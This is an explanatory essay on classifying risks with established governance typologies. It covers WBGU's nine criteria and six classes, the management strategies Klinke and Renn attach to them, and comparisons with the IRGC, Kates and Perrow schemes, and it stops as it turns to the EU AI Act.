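# Classifying AI risks with established risk-governance typologies

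## Nine criteria and six classes of risk

A risk-governance typology sorts risks into classes by stated criteria and assigns each class a type of management. Researchers and government advisers developed such typologies in the late twentieth century for hazards like nuclear power stations, pesticides and floods. The most developed comes from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU, after its German initials), a panel of scientists that has advised the German government since 1992. In 1998 the Council sorted 21 global risks into six classes with names from Greek myth. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, who helped create the scheme, later refined it.

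None of the 21 risks involved artificial intelligence. The harms people see in AI or fear from it range from a biased decision about one job applicant to a loss of human control over the technology, and it is far from obvious that one kind of regulation suits them all. Typologies address that problem for older hazards, but nobody appears to have published work that assigns AI harms to the six classes.

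### Why probability times damage was not enough

Engineers and insurers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would do. The product is the expected harm, and it lets an official compare a chemical plant with a motorway. It also hides a good deal. Take two invented risks:

- Risk A: a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people. Expected harm: 1 death a year.
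- Risk B: a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people. Expected harm: 1 death a year.

After thirty years, risk A will have caused about three accidents and thirty deaths. Insurers can price it, and they can tell from the record if the first estimate was badly wrong. Risk B will almost certainly have caused no harm. If its true probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is ten times what everyone believes, but thirty years without harm provide almost no evidence of the error.

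In *Prometheus Unbound*, a working paper that sets out the scheme in English, Klinke and Renn (1999) keep the formula for risks that are small, familiar and well measured. They argue that for these risks the product roughly matches the objective threat, and a regulator can weigh it against the benefits without any special aversion to risk. When knowledge is lacking or the damage could be catastrophic, they think risk aversion is appropriate, because simply balancing risks and benefits cannot rule out large, nasty surprises.

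Klinke and Renn also considered public attitudes to risk. In 1986 the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and a fire at a chemical warehouse in Basel poisoned the Rhine. Many people felt that these events discredited earlier official risk assessments. Klinke and Renn point out that people will tolerate harm they find justified but refuse even a slight chance of harm that someone else imposes on them. A formula with two terms cannot represent that difference, so they turned the features that people demonstrably care about into criteria that experts could score. They explicitly reject replacing risk assessment with public opinion.

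### From a council report to nine criteria

The scheme first appeared in *World in Transition*, WBGU's annual report for 1998. The report aimed to classify globally relevant risks and then match each class with tools for assessing and managing them. Renn, a WBGU member, and Klinke, an associate researcher, did most of the work on the classes.

The Council worried most about scale. The soil of Greece still shows the damage from deforestation in ancient times, but that damage stayed local, while the effects of a halt of the Gulf Stream or a new Spanish flu would not. Empirical science ordinarily proceeds by trial and error, which is a poor guide when a single error could have global consequences. For example, nobody would push a reactor past its design limits to test whether the predicted damage follows. The Council also stressed that no society can insure itself against every global risk,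 since opportunities come with risks.

The Council drew on research into how people perceive risk for its criteria, and on countries such as Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland, where regulators already used or had proposed similar lists. Outside specialists contributed papers on floods, earthquakes, gene transfer from modified crops and liability law. The Council then applied a "global filter" and an "environment filter" to select the risks within its brief. Its report reached parliament two years later with the government's reply, Bundesregierung (2000). The government welcomed the approach, mainly because the criteria went beyond the conventional view of risk, and promised to examine the recommendations one by one.

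The 1998 report and the 1999 working paper use eight criteria. Klinke and Renn's 2002 article in *Risk Analysis*, "A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management", uses nine. It adds equity, which was previously part of mobilization because people protest, among other reasons, when one group bears a risk and another gets the benefit. Scoring equity separately makes sense because an unfair distribution can last a long time without any protest, for instance when the losers are poor, scattered or unaware that they are losing.

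| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | The harm if the risk materialises, in natural units such as deaths, injuries or money |
| Probability of occurrence | How likely that damage is |
| Incertitude | What remains unknown about the risk beyond its stated probability |
| Ubiquity | How widely the damage spreads geographically |
| Persistency | How long the damage lasts |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can restore the state before the damage |
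| Delay effect | How much time passes between the triggering event and the damage |
| Violation of equity | How far those who bear the risk differ from those who benefit |
| Potential of mobilization | The social conflict and distress that the risk provokes, beyond its physical effects |

Damage covers any consequence that people judge to be bad, including both a skier's broken leg and a volcanic eruption. A probability describes a tendency and doesn't predict when an event will occur, so an event that happens on average once in a thousand years may happen next week. Klinke and Renn tie ubiquity to justice among people alive today and persistency to justice between generations.

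Persistency and reversibility are easy to confuse, but damage can be both persistent and reversible. A polluted river, for example, may stay dirty for decades if left alone, and a clean-up may still restore it. Delay, a separate criterion, is the time before the damage starts. Its cause may be physical, chemical or biological, as when a cancer appears decades after exposure to the substance that caused it.

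Incertitude has three components. The first is statistical uncertainty, which a confidence interval can express. For example, river records give a range for the height of the worst flood in a century. The second is uncertainty that experts can identify but not calculate. Hydrologists may know that new building upstream will change a river's flow but have no defensible estimate of how much. The third is ignorance of effects that nobody has thought of. The Council spoke of avoiding "future ozone holes", a reference to the harm from refrigerant gases that had seemed safe for decades.

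To account for incertitude, the Council scored probability and damage twice, once for size and once for how reliable the estimate was. The scores therefore distinguish a one-in-a-million probability based on long records from one based on a guess, whereas the simple formula treats them the same.

### Normal, intermediate and intolerable risks

The Council first used the criteria to place a risk in one of three areas, which it drew as zones on a graph with damage on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical. The guidance on Switzerland's major-accident rules already contained a similar division.

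A risk in the normal area has modest damage potential, a low or medium probability and little uncertainty about either. Its effects stay local, pass fairly soon and are largely reversible, and it causes little social conflict. The Council's examples are hydropower plants and household waste dumps. Existing law is enough for these risks, and the Council could even imagine some deregulation.

The intermediate area begins, as a rule, when any one of several conditions holds. The damage potential may be high, or the probability may approach one. The uncertainty or the margins of error may be large. The damage may be especially widespread, persistent or irreversible, provided there are grounds to suspect a causal link in the first place. Or people may be likely to protest and resist, because they see the distribution of risk as unfair or for other social and psychological reasons. Dams and hazardous-waste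 dumps belong here. The Council compared the situation to an amber traffic light. (The names vary a little: WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000), a chapter of the report's English edition, has "transitional area" for the same zone.)

A bad score on any one of the nine criteria is usually enough to keep a risk from being treated as routine. This approach is cautious, and it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides what counts as a bad score.

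A risk enters the intolerable area when it is high and its benefit is small, or when the product of probability and damage becomes extreme. The Council's examples are a reversal of the ocean circulation and a nuclear winter. The usual response is a ban or a moratorium, but the Bundesregierung's summary mentions that a society may make an exception and agree to run such a risk for the opportunities that come with it. The size of the benefit therefore affects how a risk is treated, but none of the nine criteria measures it; equity only concerns who gets the benefit. Two activities with identical scores can thus be treated differently, one with "special measures" and the other with a "ban", because their benefits differ.

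### The six classes

Klinke and Renn assign only risks outside the normal area to a class. Even if each criterion could only be high or low, eight criteria would produce 256 combinations, and nine would produce 512. Klinke and Renn reduced the number by noting that some criteria nearly always vary together and that other combinations have few or no real examples. With technologies, for example, the probability tends to fall as the possible damage rises. They then grouped risks that reach an extreme on at least one criterion, which left six classes.

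The last column of the table counts the Council's 21 risks.

| Class | Probability | Damage | What sets the class apart | Original example | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Both fairly well known | Dams | 4 |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Only the damage is fairly well known | Earthquakes | 7 |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Established cause, unknown size | BSE | 5 |
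| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Plausible cause; widespread, persistent, irreversible damage | Persistent organic pollutants | 2 |
| Cassandra | High | High | Damage comes late | Gradual climate change | 2 |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Strong public fear | Electromagnetic fields | 1 |

Damocles had to dine under a sword hung by a thread, which held but could have snapped at any moment. The Damocles class includes nuclear power stations, large chemical works, dams and meteorite impacts. Experts understand how disasters in this class would happen, and safety measures keep the probability of the man-made ones very low.

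The Cyclops class, named after the one-eyed giants, contains risks whose worst damage experts can estimate but whose probability is uncertain. For example, they can estimate the worst that an earthquake would do to a given city, but they often have too few years of observation to know how likely it is. Human behaviour can also make a probability uncertain, so the class includes AIDS and the early-warning systems for nuclear weapons. Klinke and Renn cite a Frankfurt peace research institute on serious human and maintenance failings in the Russian system. They add that people often greatly underestimate risks of this kind.

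In the Pythia class, a danger clearly exists, but its size and probability are unclear. The class is named after the oracle at Delphi, who told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. The empire turned out to be his own. BSE, or mad cow disease, was the best example in the late 1990s, when nobody knew how many people would catch the human form from infected beef. The Council also put certain genetically modified plants and a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect in this class.

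The Pandora class of risk is named after the box that let out evils nobody could put back. An example is persistent organic pollutants, such as the insecticide DDT, which stay stable in the environment for a very long time, spread across the world and build up in living things. Often there is only a reasonable suspicion about what harm they do. If the suspicion is right, compensation will hardly be possible.

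The Cassandra class, named after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed, covers risks that people know about but do not act on. Gradual climate change is the standard example. The class lies in the intolerable area because regulators would step in at once if the same damage were due next year. The long delay before the damage creates a false sense of safety, and people use the hope that somebody will find a remedy in the meantime as an excuse to wait.

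The Medusa class is named after one of the Gorgons, imaginary monsters that terrified people. Of the 21 risks, only electromagnetic fields belong to it. Very many people are exposed to them, and some blame them for cancer or for feeling unwell, but statistics show no proven harm. Experts put such risks at the edge of the normal area. This class depends more than any other on whom one believes, because it applies only where lay people and experts disagree, and using it means assuming the experts are right. If they turn out to be wrong, the risk was misclassified.

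The Council also noticed that Damocles and Cyclops risks mostly arrive as sudden events, while Pandora, Cassandra and Medusa risks develop gradually and can arise even when everything works as intended. Pythia risks have some of both. Looking only for accidents would therefore miss about half of the scheme.

The classes are less clearly separated than the table suggests. Gradual climate change falls under Cassandra, self-reinforcing climate change under Pythia, and a collapse of the ocean circulation under Cyclops. The collapse is also one of the examples of an intolerable risk. Genetic engineering appears only as "certain applications". A class therefore applies to a particular path from cause to damage, and classifying a whole technology at once misreads the scheme.

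The sources also disagree about the Cassandra class. Klinke and Renn count its probability and damage as known. In the Council's table, which the Bundesregierung reprinted, the probability is rather high but confidence in that estimate is rather low. A critic of climate policy in 1998 could have based a case on that low confidence. "Known" in this class probably means known well enough that whether to delay is no longer a scientific question, and deciding when that point has been reached is itself a judgment.

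Most of the criteria have little effect on which class a risk is assigned to. For Damocles, Cyclops and Pythia, Klinke and Renn mark every criterion except probability and damage as "not decisive". Persistency distinguishes Pandora, delay distinguishes Cassandra, and mobilization distinguishes Medusa. Equity, added in 2002, has no class of its own. It can help to move a risk out of the normal area, but it doesn't affect which class the risk is then placed in.

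### The decision tree, with a dam as the example

The Council arranged the procedure as a decision tree with three questions. In a hypothetical example, a dam holds a reservoir above a valley with 20,000 inhabitants, and engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each year. If a failure killed everyone in the valley, the expected harm would be two deaths a year, fewer than occur on many stretches of road.

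The first question in the tree is whether enough is known about the risk to classify it. Assessors must reasonably suspect that the trigger causes the damage, and they must be able to identify the possible damage and roughly estimate its probability. A risk that fails this test counts as unknown and leaves the tree. The advice for unknown risks is cautious development, more robust surroundings, more research and an early-warning system. The dam easily passes the test because engineers know how dams fail and can tell from a map of the valley where the water would go.

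Applying this opening question strictly would conflict with two of the six classes. Pandora and Pythia are for risks whose probability nobody can determine, so requiring even rough estimates would exclude many of these risks before they could be classified. The Council must have had a loose standard in mind, but it is hard to tell how loose, and for a new technology the answer determines whether the six classes apply at all.

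The next step is to decide whether the risk is normal. The dam does well on several criteria. The damage would stay in one valley and follow within hours, and the survivors could rebuild most of the town, although the deaths would be irreversible. It does less well on equity if the electricity goes to a distant city. The extent of damage rules out the normal area, because 20,000 people could die, however small the expected harm. The risk is not intolerable on these figures either, because the dam supplies power and water and two expected deaths a year are not extreme. It therefore belongs in the intermediate area. The Council counts a hydropower plant as normal in its examples, presumably because the catastrophe would come from the stored water and not from the turbines.

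The last question is which class the risk belongs to. The tree simply branches six ways at this point, without any order of testing. The definitions of the classes do allow one, though, and five tests in sequence are enough to separate all six:

1. Do experts rate both probability and damage as low while the public is alarmed? Then it is a Medusa risk.
2. Are probability and damage both high, with the damage a long way off? Then it is a Cassandra risk.
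3. Is the cause merely plausible, and would the damage be widespread, persistent and irreversible? Then it is a Pandora risk.
4. Is the cause established, but the size of the damage as uncertain as its probability? Then it is a Pythia risk.
5. Is the damage high and fairly well known? Then a low and fairly well known probability makes it a Damocles risk, and an uncertain probability makes it a Cyclops risk.

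For the dam, the first four answers are no. Experts take the damage seriously, it would come at once, it would stay in the valley, and its maximum is known. The class then depends on how well supported the 1 in 10,000 probability is. If it rests on long experience with similar dams and on regular inspections, the dam is a Damocles risk, which is how the Council classified dams in general. An old dam in an earthquake zone, with half its maintenance records missing, would be better placed under Cyclops. A regulator's first job is to reduce the possible damage in the Damocles case and to find out the probability in the Cyclops case.

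A risk's class depends on what people know about the hazard as well as on the hazard itself, and it can change. Klinke and Renn illustrate this with an imaginary chemical that is used around the world, breaks down very slowly and may do irreversible harm. It starts as a Pandora risk and moves to Pythia if governments limit its spread. Once researchers establish how much damage it can do, it becomes a Cyclops risk. If the probability of that damage proves low, it moves to Damocles. If the probability proves high, it moves to Cassandra when the damage is delayed, and the chemical is banned or quickly replaced when there is no delay. New knowledge can make a risk look better or worse, so more research does not guarantee a milder rule.

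### What the authors left open or excluded

The whole scheme depends on the words "high" and "low", but Klinke and Renn give no general figures for them, such as how many deaths make the damage high or what probability still counts as low. They leave these figures out deliberately, because they hold that a decision about risk needs value judgments about which criteria should count, how to trade one against another, and how to cope with the remaining uncertainty. In their view, experts should supply the best available estimates, but social and political bodies should decide how much risk a society tolerates.

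Klinke and Renn are less consistent about who should classify risks. They write that where nobody disputes the data, classification can happen "almost automatically", and advisory bodies or agency specialists should take charge of it. Yet in the same passage they insist that classification is not a scientific task. Both statements can hold only if someone has already set the thresholds, a step they leave to each regulator. When experts disagree, they suggest a pooled analysis of existing studies or Delphi procedures, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. If the dispute continues, a political body has to weigh the evidence, and if the public is angry, citizens should join the discussion. They admit that for risks that cross borders, suitable bodies are weak or do not exist.

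The Bundesregierung notes that putting a risk in a class does not by itself make the risk acceptable or unacceptable, and that it still has to be weighed further.

The scheme was also designed for global environmental risks. In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn later extended the criteria and classes to systemic risks, whose effects spread well beyond the field where the harm begins. Two exclusions limit the scheme's scope more than its original focus does.

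The first concerns damage with a probability of almost one. Klinke and Renn reason that if such damage is large, it is plainly intolerable and needs no classification. They consider these cases rare among technologies and common among natural hazards. Cassandra risks are also nearly certain, but the typology still includes them because the damage is delayed, which keeps people from treating it as nearly certain.

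The 2002 article also leaves out small accidents that do limited damage each time and claim many victims only because so many people use the technology. Car crashes are an example. Suppose 50 million people drive and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash in a given year. No single crash is a catastrophe, and each driver's risk is small, but about 5,000 people will die every year. Whether this is a small risk or a near-certain disaster depends on whether one counts by the crash or by the year. The article counts by the crash, so these accidents fall outside its six classes however large the annual toll.

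## What each class asks of a regulator, and what other schemes ask

Klinke and Renn rank three strategies for each of the six classes and list instruments for carrying them out. They write mainly for national governments, the European Union and international institutions. Many of the instruments are treaties and international agencies, because there is no world government.

All the strategies aim to bring a risk into the normal area, where existing law, insurance and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits are enough to manage it. They don't aim to eliminate the risk, so some people will still be harmed, but on a scale that regulators already know how to handle.

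### Three styles of management

Klinke and Renn give each pair of classes a leading management style. Damocles and Cyclops get a risk-based style (the 1999 working paper says "science-based"), because experts know enough about the damage to estimate what a safety measure would achieve. For Pythia and Pandora, scientific estimates are missing or hotly disputed, so the leading style is precautionary. The regulator limits the risk on a reasonable suspicion of serious harm, without waiting for proof. Cassandra and Medusa get a discursive style, which means organised discussion among experts, officials and the people affected. Klinke and Renn see little scientific uncertainty in these two classes, but people react too weakly to a Cassandra risk and too strongly to a Medusa risk.

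The other styles keep a place in every class, but they "take a back seat".

| Class | Leading style | First priority | Second priority | Third priority | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Risk-based | Reduce the possible disaster | Increase resilience | Emergency management | Research into substitutes, strict liability, licensing, backup systems |
| Cyclops | Risk-based, partly precautionary | Find out the probability | Prevent surprises | Emergency management | Monitoring, national and international risk centres, strict liability, compulsory insurance |
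| Pythia | Precautionary | Apply precaution strictly | Improve knowledge | Emergency management | Technical standards, limits on place and time of use, early-warning systems |
| Pandora | Precautionary | Develop substitutes | Reduce and contain the source | Emergency management | Subsidies for alternatives, exposure limits, bans |
| Cassandra | Discursive | Strengthen long-term responsibility | Reduce the risk step by step | Contingency management | Codes of conduct, long-term international institutions, funds, fees and quantity limits |
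| Medusa | Discursive | Build confidence | Improve knowledge | Risk communication | Independent information bodies, public participation in licensing, social research |

The ranking matters more than the instruments, many of which recur across classes. Licensing, monitoring and training appear under Damocles, Cyclops and Pythia, and every class except Medusa ends with plans for when things go wrong.

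For a Damocles risk, a regulator's first priority is to reduce the possible damage. The hypothetical dam above 20,000 people has two expected deaths a year. Engineers could lower the reservoir so that a failure would kill only 2,000 people, or strengthen the wall so that failure became ten times less likely. Either measure cuts the expected deaths to 0.2 a year. But the lower reservoir limits the disaster to 2,000 deaths even if the engineers have misjudged the probability, whereas the stronger wall leaves 20,000 people exposed to a failure that may be more likely than estimated.

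With a Cyclops risk, research and monitoring come first because nobody knows how likely the disaster is. The results may take years, so other measures are needed in the meantime. One is strict liability, which makes an operator pay for damage even if it was not careless. Klinke and Renn count liability among the ways of gaining knowledge, since an operator who must pay for any accident has a reason to find out how one could happen. Liability works only if a court can trace the damage to the operator, which may be why they add "if useful" when they suggest it for Pandora and Cassandra. They also propose compulsory insurance for Cyclops risks such as floods that threaten housing estates. That would protect victims if the operator went bankrupt, but insurers base premiums on probabilities, which are uncertain in this class.

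Regulators can take precautions in the Pythia class without imposing a ban. One recommended rule is ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", under which an operator keeps reducing exposure until further cuts would be unreasonable. A regulator can enforce it without knowing exactly how dangerous the exposure is, although it is hard to judge what is reasonable with no idea of the danger. Regulators can also limit where and for how long an activity is allowed, for instance by permitting a modified crop in a few fields for two seasons and watching what happens.

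Such trials are less reassuring for a Pandora risk, because the damage might spread everywhere and last. Klinke and Renn therefore give priority to substitutes, which let people stop using the suspect substance but keep its benefits. But a substitute can be a Pandora risk too. The refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, for example, had replaced poisonous and flammable ones.

The advice on Cassandra risks is surprisingly mild for risks in the intolerable area, where the usual response is a ban. The first priority is to get states and multinational companies to commit to long-term goals, and binding limits on quantities come second. Klinke and Renn blame short election periods for the lack of political will, since they give politicians little reason to deal with distant harm. A ban is no use if no government will pass it, so they start by building the will to act. Voluntary codes may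 not produce that will, because the companies that sign them often profit from the delay.

For Medusa risks, they do not think explaining the facts will be enough. Independent, respected institutions should report the research, and the people affected should have a say in licensing. If the research confirms that the source is harmless, the risk does not need to be reduced.

### How a risk moves between classes

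Regulators can move a risk to a different class by learning more about it or by changing it, for example by limiting how far it spreads. Klinke and Renn imagine a persistent chemical that starts in the Pandora class, in the upper third of the intermediate area, because the range of uncertainty about it extends into the intolerable area. The regulator should fund research on the chemical and limit its use at the same time.

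If the research confirms that the damage is irreversible or very persistent, the regulator should quickly ban or replace the chemical. But a ban is far less effective when harm appears long after exposure, because people and places exposed years ago will still be harmed. The chemical then moves towards the Cassandra class, and the regulator has to persuade governments and producers to take responsibility for damage that nobody can see yet.

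If containment works, the chemical passes through Pythia to Cyclops as researchers establish how much damage it does. If technical measures can then reduce the damage to an ordinary level, the chemical moves straight to the normal area. If the damage stays high but proves improbable, the regulator treats the chemical as a Damocles risk and keeps trying to shrink the possible disaster. If every tool fails, a political decision remains about whether the benefits are large enough to tolerate a small chance of a great disaster. If they are not, the chemical moves to the intolerable area.

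Even when a regulator succeeds in reducing a risk, a dispute can follow because the public may not believe the risk has fallen. Klinke and Renn cite the "Castor" transports of nuclear waste in Germany, where a loss of credibility was enough to bring people onto the streets. They think the health risk was low, although radiation had exceeded the limits in isolated cases. They warn that regulators who have been through many such disputes may prefer to ban a normal risk. They advise treating it as a Medusa risk instead, giving the public more control over regulation and holding operators to the law.

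A risk can change class without anyone becoming safer. When researchers find out how much damage a chemical does, it moves from Pythia to Cyclops but remains just as poisonous. The rules change because a regulator who knows the damage can choose measures to limit it. This gives producers a good reason to pay for research, but also a reason to prefer research that leads to a milder class. Klinke and Renn call for continuous monitoring and checks on whether each measure has reduced the risk, and they admit that this takes time, institutions and money.

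### Four categories based on knowledge

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit organisation that advises policymakers, published a simpler scheme in 2005. Renn chaired the team that developed it, so any agreement with the six classes is not independent support for them. The revised *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (IRGC, 2017) sorts risks by what makes them hard to understand or agree on.

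| Category | Source of difficulty | Example | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Hardly any | Car accidents | Routine rules, such as compulsory seat belts | Regulators and industry experts |
| Complex | Causes are hard to identify and measure | Failure of a large electricity grid | Expert modelling and robust design | The same, plus outside scientists |
| Uncertain | Data are missing or poor | Release of new organisms | Precaution and resilience | The same, plus affected stakeholders |
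| Ambiguous | People see the risk differently or hold different values | Growth hormones for cattle | Discussion to resolve conflicts and build trust | The same, plus civil society |

IRGC calls the last column an "escalator" because each step up adds a group. Outside scientists join to improve the estimates. Affected stakeholders join when estimates alone are not enough to decide how much caution is worth its drawbacks. At the top, the whole society debates the risk and what lies behind it. Most risks mix several categories, so IRGC suggests choosing participants by the dominant one. This gives the classification some political weight, since an agency that labels a risk simple excludes almost everyone else from the discussion.

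Robustness, the strategy for complex risks, is easy to confuse with resilience, the strategy for uncertain ones. A robust system withstands a threat, even one that its designers did not fully anticipate, while a resilient system recovers after something has gone wrong. For example, a town becomes more robust by building its flood wall higher than flood models suggest is necessary, and more resilient by giving the hospital its own generator.

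IRGC assigns risks to its four categories without considering severity, which it judges separately when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. These three levels closely resemble WBGU's three areas. Car accidents therefore fit easily into the IRGC scheme as simple risks with a known remedy, while Klinke and Renn's 2002 article leaves them out.

IRGC's categories also leave out delay, although IRGC mentions it among other features worth noting. This makes a Cassandra risk hard to place. A slow harm that scientists understand well looks simple or complex, so the advice is to leave it to routine management or to experts. That advice doesn't help much if the experts have been right about the harm for years and nobody has acted.

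The two schemes also treat public disagreement differently. Putting a risk in the Medusa class assumes that the experts are right and the public is mistaken, whereas calling it ambiguous accepts that people can reasonably differ. IRGC's example is genetically modified crops in Europe. Industry promoted their benefits, while much of the public feared harm, doubted the benefits and distrusted companies' evidence. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to restrict or ban these crops on their own territory even if the European food safety authority has approved them. WBGU had put certain modified plants in the Pythia class, where the remedy is containment and more research. Research can settle whether a crop harms butterflies, but it won't resolve the objections of the many people who dislike the kind of farming these crops belong to.

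### Hazard profiles and normal accidents

Researchers in the United States had built their own typologies in the 1980s. In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) scored 93 technological hazards on 12 scales for physical, biological and social features. They called the resulting profile "hazardousness" and proposed using it to decide systematically which hazards to manage first. This produces a list of priorities but gives little guidance on which kind of rule suits a hazard.

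In pilot experiments, the profile seemed to capture much of what worried lay people. This complicates the idea behind the Medusa class. If public concern largely follows features that researchers can score, people who fear a technology with few recorded deaths may be responding to something real about it, such as its capacity for catastrophe. The experiments make it harder to dismiss public concern as ignorance, though they do not show that any particular fear is correct.

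In *Managing Technological Hazards*, a later chapter, Kates lists five marks of an extremely hazardous technology that came out of this work:

- It is designed to kill living things, like pesticides.
- It contains material that stays potent for a long time and does its harm late, like asbestos.
- It can cause a catastrophe, like a jumbo jet.
- It does harm persistently and almost everywhere, like motor vehicles.
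- It may cause damage on a global scale that nobody has yet measured, like acid rain.

Jumbo jets would fit the Damocles class well, and asbestos has the delayed harm that characterizes the Cassandra class. The other examples show how different criteria can change a risk's classification. This scheme counts cars as extremely hazardous because the harm adds up over many small accidents. It also considers intention to kill, which is not one of WBGU's criteria, so WBGU would classify an insecticide like any other chemical with the same effects.

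Kates doubted the institutions that would have to manage these hazards. A decade or more after most regulatory agencies were created, federal standards covered only a few of the hundreds of known toxic substances in the air, and insurance companies seemed overwhelmed. Much of Klinke and Renn's table depends on the same kinds of institutions. Kates thought the best protection against surprise was scientists who know a technology well but have no part in developing or producing it.

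In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by two properties. The first is whether their parts interact in a simple sequence or in complex ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is whether they are loosely coupled, so that people have time to step in after a failure, or tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can stop it. An assembly line is simple and fairly loose, a dam is simple and tight, and a university is complex and loose.

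Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. He argued that small failures in these systems will eventually combine in unexpected ways and escalate before anyone understands what is happening. He called this a "normal" accident because it follows from the design, however careful the staff. Better management can help only to a limited extent, in his view, because operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something odd happens, but tight coupling requires them to follow fixed procedures without hesitation.

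He then weighed each system's potential for catastrophe against what society would lose without it, and sorted the systems into three groups. He argued that society should tolerate and improve some, including chemical plants and aircraft; restrict others, such as shipping and recombinant DNA research; and abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

### Nuclear power under three schemes

WBGU placed nuclear power stations in the Damocles class, so a regulator who follows Klinke and Renn would first try to reduce the damage that the worst accident could do, through design changes and subsidies for alternative energy sources. The regulator would next turn to strict licensing, backup systems and international control, and then to emergency plans. The plants could keep running in the meantime. A government would have to decide whether the electricity was worth the remaining risk only if these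 measures failed to reduce the danger enough.

IRGC uses nuclear power as an example of a tolerable risk without assigning it to one of the four categories. The safety of a single reactor looks complex, because it is hard to work out how its many parts can fail. The question of whether to have reactors at all fits the ambiguous category better. Governments drew different conclusions from the Fukushima accident in 2011. Many imposed moratoria or began to phase out nuclear power, while others kept supporting new plants to meet their energy needs and reduce air pollution and carbon dioxide emissions. On this reading, IRGC's advice is to hold a broad public debate, which could end with new reactors or with none.

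Perrow's advice is to close nuclear plants. He disagrees with Klinke and Renn about whether engineers can know the probability of a disaster and reduce it by adding safety systems. Klinke and Renn recommend redundancy, meaning spare parts or systems that take over when others fail. Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in one emergency in a million. But if one emergency in a thousand involves a flood that stops every pump, the chance of losing all three is about a thousand times higher. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators. Perrow also thought that extra safety devices make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

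If Perrow is right, the probability of a reactor disaster is much less certain than WBGU assumed, and nuclear power looks more like a Cyclops risk. The first priority would then be to find out that probability. Perrow's scheme also separates nuclear plants from dams, which WBGU puts in the same class, because a dam has fewer parts that can behave in ways its operators don't expect. The scheme's weakness is that it can't predict how often normal accidents will happen, so a system that fails once in fifty years could sit in the same corner of his chart as one that fails once in fifty thousand. Other researchers have pointed out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and leave little room for error, yet go for years without a disaster.

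### The dispute over precaution

Critics of precaution object that nearly every new technology gives someone reason for suspicion, and that nobody can prove a thing harmless. They say a regulator who demands such proof will stop useful inventions along with dangerous ones. Klinke and Renn partly agree. They write that innovation implies taking risks, and cite the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called the drive towards zero risk the highest risk of all. IRGC likewise argues that regulators of synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems, should not simply prohibit or restrict every development that involves uncertainty.

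Klinke and Renn make precaution the leading approach only for Pythia and Pandora, where nobody has reliable figures. Even there, precaution requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, and research continues alongside the restrictions so that better knowledge can move the risk to a class with different rules. This answers the charge that precaution would block everything, but it leaves open how much evidence makes a suspicion reasonable, which is the subject of most real disputes about precaution.

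The best argument for waiting is that a government can lift a ban later but cannot remove a pollutant that has spread across the world. Whether this justifies a delay depends on what the delay costs and how likely the damage is. For example, a pesticide might earn farmers €10 million a year but carry a risk of €2 billion in permanent damage as soon as they use it. Three years of research would show whether it does this damage, at a cost of €30 million in lost income. If the chance of damage is 5%, waiting avoids an expected loss of €100 million and is clearly worthwhile. At 1%, it avoids only €20 million, and the farmers should go ahead. For Pythia and Pandora risks, however, nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 1%, so precaution is a value judgment about which mistake would be worse.

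A harder objection for them is that caution about one risk can increase another. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The decision tree covers one risk at a time, so a regulator could follow it for nuclear power without considering the risks of coal. IRGC does tell regulators to compare the risks of possible substitutes and to consider the trade-offs that a safety measure creates.

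### The dispute over public deliberation

Many risk experts doubt that the public should help decide about technical dangers. Klinke and Renn concede that public perceptions rest partly on bias, anecdotes, sensation and false ideas about how much of a substance is harmful. They describe an Augsburg newspaper that bought a steam-driven printing press in 1824. One of its editors announced that he would write in a nearby park and never enter the print shop again, and passers-by avoided the street.

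They reply that estimates of risk should be kept separate from value judgments. Experts should estimate the size of the risk, because a widely held mistake about it could kill people. But experts have no special authority on the value judgments, and they often disagree about them.

Discussion takes time, and IRGC warns of "paralysis by analysis" when too many people take part in a decision about a trivial risk. It also describes a case in which participation seems to have helped. North Sea herring stocks collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early warnings, and the fishery had to close. When stocks fell dangerously low again in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and the people affected took part in the decision. By 2003 the herring had recovered without a closure. IRGC attributes this success to good science combined with attention to the concerns of fishermen and industry. But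 the regulators also acted sooner the second time and knew more about how the stocks behaved, so it is hard to say how much participation contributed.

L'Aquila, Italy, shows what can go wrong when officials set out to reassure people. In 2009, after weeks of small tremors, the authorities called a meeting with members of the national commission on major risks. IRGC reports that the scientists described the evidence as uncertain, but the authorities told residents to stay calm and said the scientists had concluded that no major earthquake was imminent. A major earthquake struck six days after the meeting. A court sentenced the commission's members to prison for manslaughter, and the scientists were cleared only on appeal. The officials had tried to build confidence, much as a hurried regulator might with a Medusa risk, and had left out the uncertainty that residents needed to consider when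 deciding where to sleep.

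## Which criteria AI laws and company policies use

Legislators and AI companies have written tests for which AI risks need special rules. None of the main tests uses all nine of the Council's criteria. Several closely match one of the criteria, a few reverse one, and others concern things the Council did not score.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, defines risk in Article 3(2) as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The engineers' formula uses the same two terms, but the Act's definition doesn't require multiplying them.

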